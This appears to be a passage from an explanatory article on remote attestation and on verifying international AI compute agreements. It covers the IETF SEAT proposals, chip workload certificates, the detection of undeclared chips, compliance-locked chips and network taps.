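The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is responsible for a common solution. At the end of August 2026, it had not settled on a design. The proposals included one for attestation after the handshake and two for attestation both during and after it. Judging by their file names, the group had not formally adopted any of them. An earlier proposal for attestation during the handshake had been withdrawn by its authors on 23 July.

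Sardar and colleagues report that both combined proposals fail their test for the data key. The researchers' supporters in the group have asked what security property a combination provides that attestation after the handshake does not, and the researchers know of none. SC Media reports that SEAT is making formal verification part of its standards work. Until the group agrees on a standard, a hospital has to ask each provider when attestation happens, what the free field contains and who can obtain the TLS private key.

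### Choosing defences for different attackers

Linking evidence to the connection does not make the evidence harder to forge, because someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a quote containing whatever exporter or key share the hospital expects. Chip endorsements would expose that forgery, but they do not prevent someone from relaying a quote from the insurer's real server, because that quote contains the right chip ID.

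| Attack | Evidence linked to the connection | The insurer endorses its own chips | An independent data centre endorses its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a quote with a key from another machine | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| An outsider relays a genuine quote from the insurer's server | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| The insurer attacks the hardware that runs its own workflow | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it if the insurer cannot reach the machine |

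A hospital worried only about outsiders can combine the first two defences, which adds roughly ten milliseconds per connection, according to the published figures. If the hospital distrusts the insurer itself, it also needs a third party to keep the insurer away from the machine, and that is much more expensive than any of the cryptography.

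## Attestation between states that distrust each other

A hospital can ask an independent data centre to keep the insurer away from a server, but nobody can keep a government away from a machine on its own territory. A state that has promised to limit its AI development can order chip makers and cloud companies to help it cheat, and can pay a laboratory to extract signing keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how a rival could still check such a promise. The working paper, written for the US research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

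Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes a formal AI dialogue and an emergency incident channel between the United States and China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement their presidents reached on 19 November. Neither government announced a method for verifying compliance.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. The verifier must establish that the state described its declared computing accurately, that the declared models and data comply with the rule, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If the verifier would catch 99% of false descriptions but only 30% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will hide a data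 centre, and the verifier will have about a 30% chance of catching it.

### What a chip would sign

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates, which are statements a chip signs about the work it has done.

| Subject | What the chip would sign | What the verifier could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | This code and data produced this model | The run used no prohibited data and stayed within a limit |
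| Evaluation | This model got this result in this test | The developer ran a required safety test |
| Output | This model produced this output from this input | The model in use is the one that passed the test |

The certificates depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would do the following:

1. It receives a job from the state's engineers, who declare whether the job is training and where in memory the model and data are.
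2. It compares this declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chips. It has to examine the inside of the job, because engineers could disguise a prohibited model as harmless output.
3. It runs any required tests, or records enough for the verifier to run them later.
4. It signs the certificate and adds one to a counter that the engineers cannot reset.

The counter addresses a weakness of KNOX and PAL\*M, whose operators could discard bad runs. If a chip's counter is at 412 but the state has submitted only 411 certificates, one is missing.

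Step 2 is an unsolved research problem. The state could also add chips without the approved software to a cluster and let them exchange unlogged data. The certified chips would therefore have to confirm that every other chip in the cluster runs the software too.

### Who designed the chips

A chip's signature is weak evidence if the chip's designer is helping the inspected state to cheat. If China used Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to consider whether hidden circuits were signing false certificates. If China used American chips, the inspectors might trust the signatures, but the Chinese government would have to consider whether the chips contained hidden circuits for spying or sabotage.

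Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips, scan each layer (a modern chip can have up to 100) with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with a disclosed design. The inspectors would also have to look for backdoors in the design itself and take away the designer's usual authority to approve firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a recent survey of such methods, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

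Even an honest designer can make mistakes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Baker and colleagues add that chip companies have commercial reasons to favour speed over security, and that a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture.

### A rule limiting training runs

Suppose the certificates work perfectly and a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A state declares 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and reports on them after 180 days, a total of 432 million chip-hours. Suppose also that a chip averages $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second during training, about 40% of its peak.

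| Activity | Chip-hours | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 50 million | $7.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training the same model further | 12.5 million | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Answering users' requests | 350 million | None |
| Idle or under repair | 19.5 million | None |
| Total | 432 million | $9.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

The certificate for the further training names the earlier model as its starting point, so the verifier adds the two amounts. The total is below the limit, every signature is valid, and no chip-hours are missing.

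But the state actually owns 120,000 chips and has left 20,000 off the inventory. In the same 180 days, those chips could perform

$$20{,}000 \times 180 \times 86{,}400 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 1.24 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, which is enough for a prohibited run. Everything in the certificates is still true. They show that no declared chip took part in a prohibited run. To conclude that no such run took place, the verifier also needs the premise that the state declared all its chips, and the certificates contain no evidence for that.

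The inventory has to be quite accurate, because about 16,000 hidden chips could reach the limit in 180 days, and about 4,000 could in two years. The state could also split a run between hidden chips and unexplained time on declared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter threshold for each check, such as half the overall limit.

Even with a complete inventory and accurate certificates, developers could get around limits on training operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways to do this. For example, a developer can train a small model to reproduce a larger one's abilities, or improve a model's answers by using more computation when the model runs.

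### Looking for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, public research has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million may be in ordinary use, but it is 50 times the number of chips hidden in the example.

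Satellites can reliably find an undisguised data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. If a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state could put chips under the sea, but would find it easier to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

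Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers clusters of just 16 H100s, because developers can spread a training run over hundreds of small sites. Each cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and runs day and night. Few businesses have such a steady load. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six did. In one precedent, a Canadian utility cut electricity theft by more than 80% after comparing the power it sent down its lines with its customers' meter readings. Parshall estimates that the cannabis growers responsible for the theft used 20 to 40 kilowatts per site.

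A cluster would not stand out inside a factory that uses at least five times as much power, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall finds that many scenarios would require roughly 30,000 visits, about the number of inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. It also uses American data, and a verifier abroad would need honest records from utilities that the inspected state may control.

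Baker and colleagues would instead track chips from manufacture to destruction and inspect a random sample. This is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them, but the verifier would still have to locate the millions already sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing similar checks on exported chips first, including live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera.

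### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach is to make hidden chips useless. The compliance-locked chip that Baker and colleagues describe would slow down unless it regularly received a licence, a short message signed by the verifier. The verifier would issue a licence only after checking the chip's workload certificates. A hidden chip submits no certificates, so its licence would run out. In one scheme Ansari describes, the chip's performance then falls to 1%, so the 20,000 hidden chips in the example would be equivalent to 200.

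The extra circuits would take little space. One design puts 10,000 separate licence-checking blocks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, which would add about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors. It is much harder to make the lock withstand tampering by a state that has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. Existing chips have no such lock, so the verifier would still have to find older clusters. It would also have to find any factory that could make unlocked chips.

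The political risk may be a greater obstacle. A government that can withhold licences can shut down a rival's data centres during an unrelated dispute, and Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. Shared control would still allow this if every government had to approve a renewal, because any one of them could refuse and so shut down another's chips. Requiring every government to approve a shutdown instead would let a single ally of the violator block it.

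Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which a few known chips belonging to the inspected state issue the licences and the verifier monitors their communications. The verifier could see requests from undeclared chips but could not refuse them, so it could not stop a violation. This version seems easier for a state to accept.

### Six layers, with and without trusted chips

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification rather than relying on the chips alone. Each layer should eventually be able to perform all four checks.

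| Layer | What the verifier does | If it distrusts the chips' signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Checks workload certificates and relies on compliance locks | Fails |
| Network taps | Records samples of the data passing between chips and compares them with the declared work | Still works if both sides trust the taps |
| Analogue sensors | Measures power use and re-runs samples of the declared work on secure computers | Still works, but with a margin of error |
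| Whistleblower programmes | Gives staff a protected way to report violations | Still works |
| Interviews | Questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Still works |
| National intelligence | Uses informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Still works, even without the state's cooperation |

Five layers therefore remain usable in principle, but taps and sensors have technical problems. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only a sample of the traffic. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the tap records only ciphertext unless the state shares the keys. Sensors are imprecise because the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to about 90%, and power readings do not translate simply into operations. If sensors left 20% of the declared chip-hours in the example unexplained, the state would have enough time for a prohibited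 run without any hidden chips.

Re-running samples of work also requires keeping users' prompts, which conflicts with promises of zero data retention. Baker and colleagues suggest storing a small random sample for a few days. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap that does not require a processor both sides trust. It sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world, hashes everything that enters or leaves, and sends the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter, which has no processor to tamper with, lets the inspected state confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The verifier can later choose some hashes and require the state to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the state has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have about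 a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record. The tap would make it hard to send out the results of a secret job, but would not directly prevent the job from running.

The layers that depend on people need no new hardware. A large AI project involves many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. But a state could give secret work to a small, closely watched team, and AI that automates research would let it keep that team even smaller.

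If none of this gives enough assurance about declared chips, the verifier can insist that the owner switch them off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this and use inspections or other approved methods to confirm that the chips stay off.

### Readiness and cost

Baker and colleagues think states could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but expect cheats to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. They give no dates for these technical layers. To show how expensive insecure chips could be, they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would cost about $600 billion, although prices vary and some chips might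 not need replacing.

Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Protected GPUs can now work together, so Ansari's statement that they cannot is out of date, but a large training run would need thousands of them.

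The most encouraging revision concerns network taps. Baker and colleagues expected the strongest versions to require redesigned hardware next to each chip, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. The device would then have to withstand attacks by a state's best engineers. It does not cover undeclared chips, so a verifier would still need inspectors, electricity records or an informant to find the 20,000 chips missing from the inventory.
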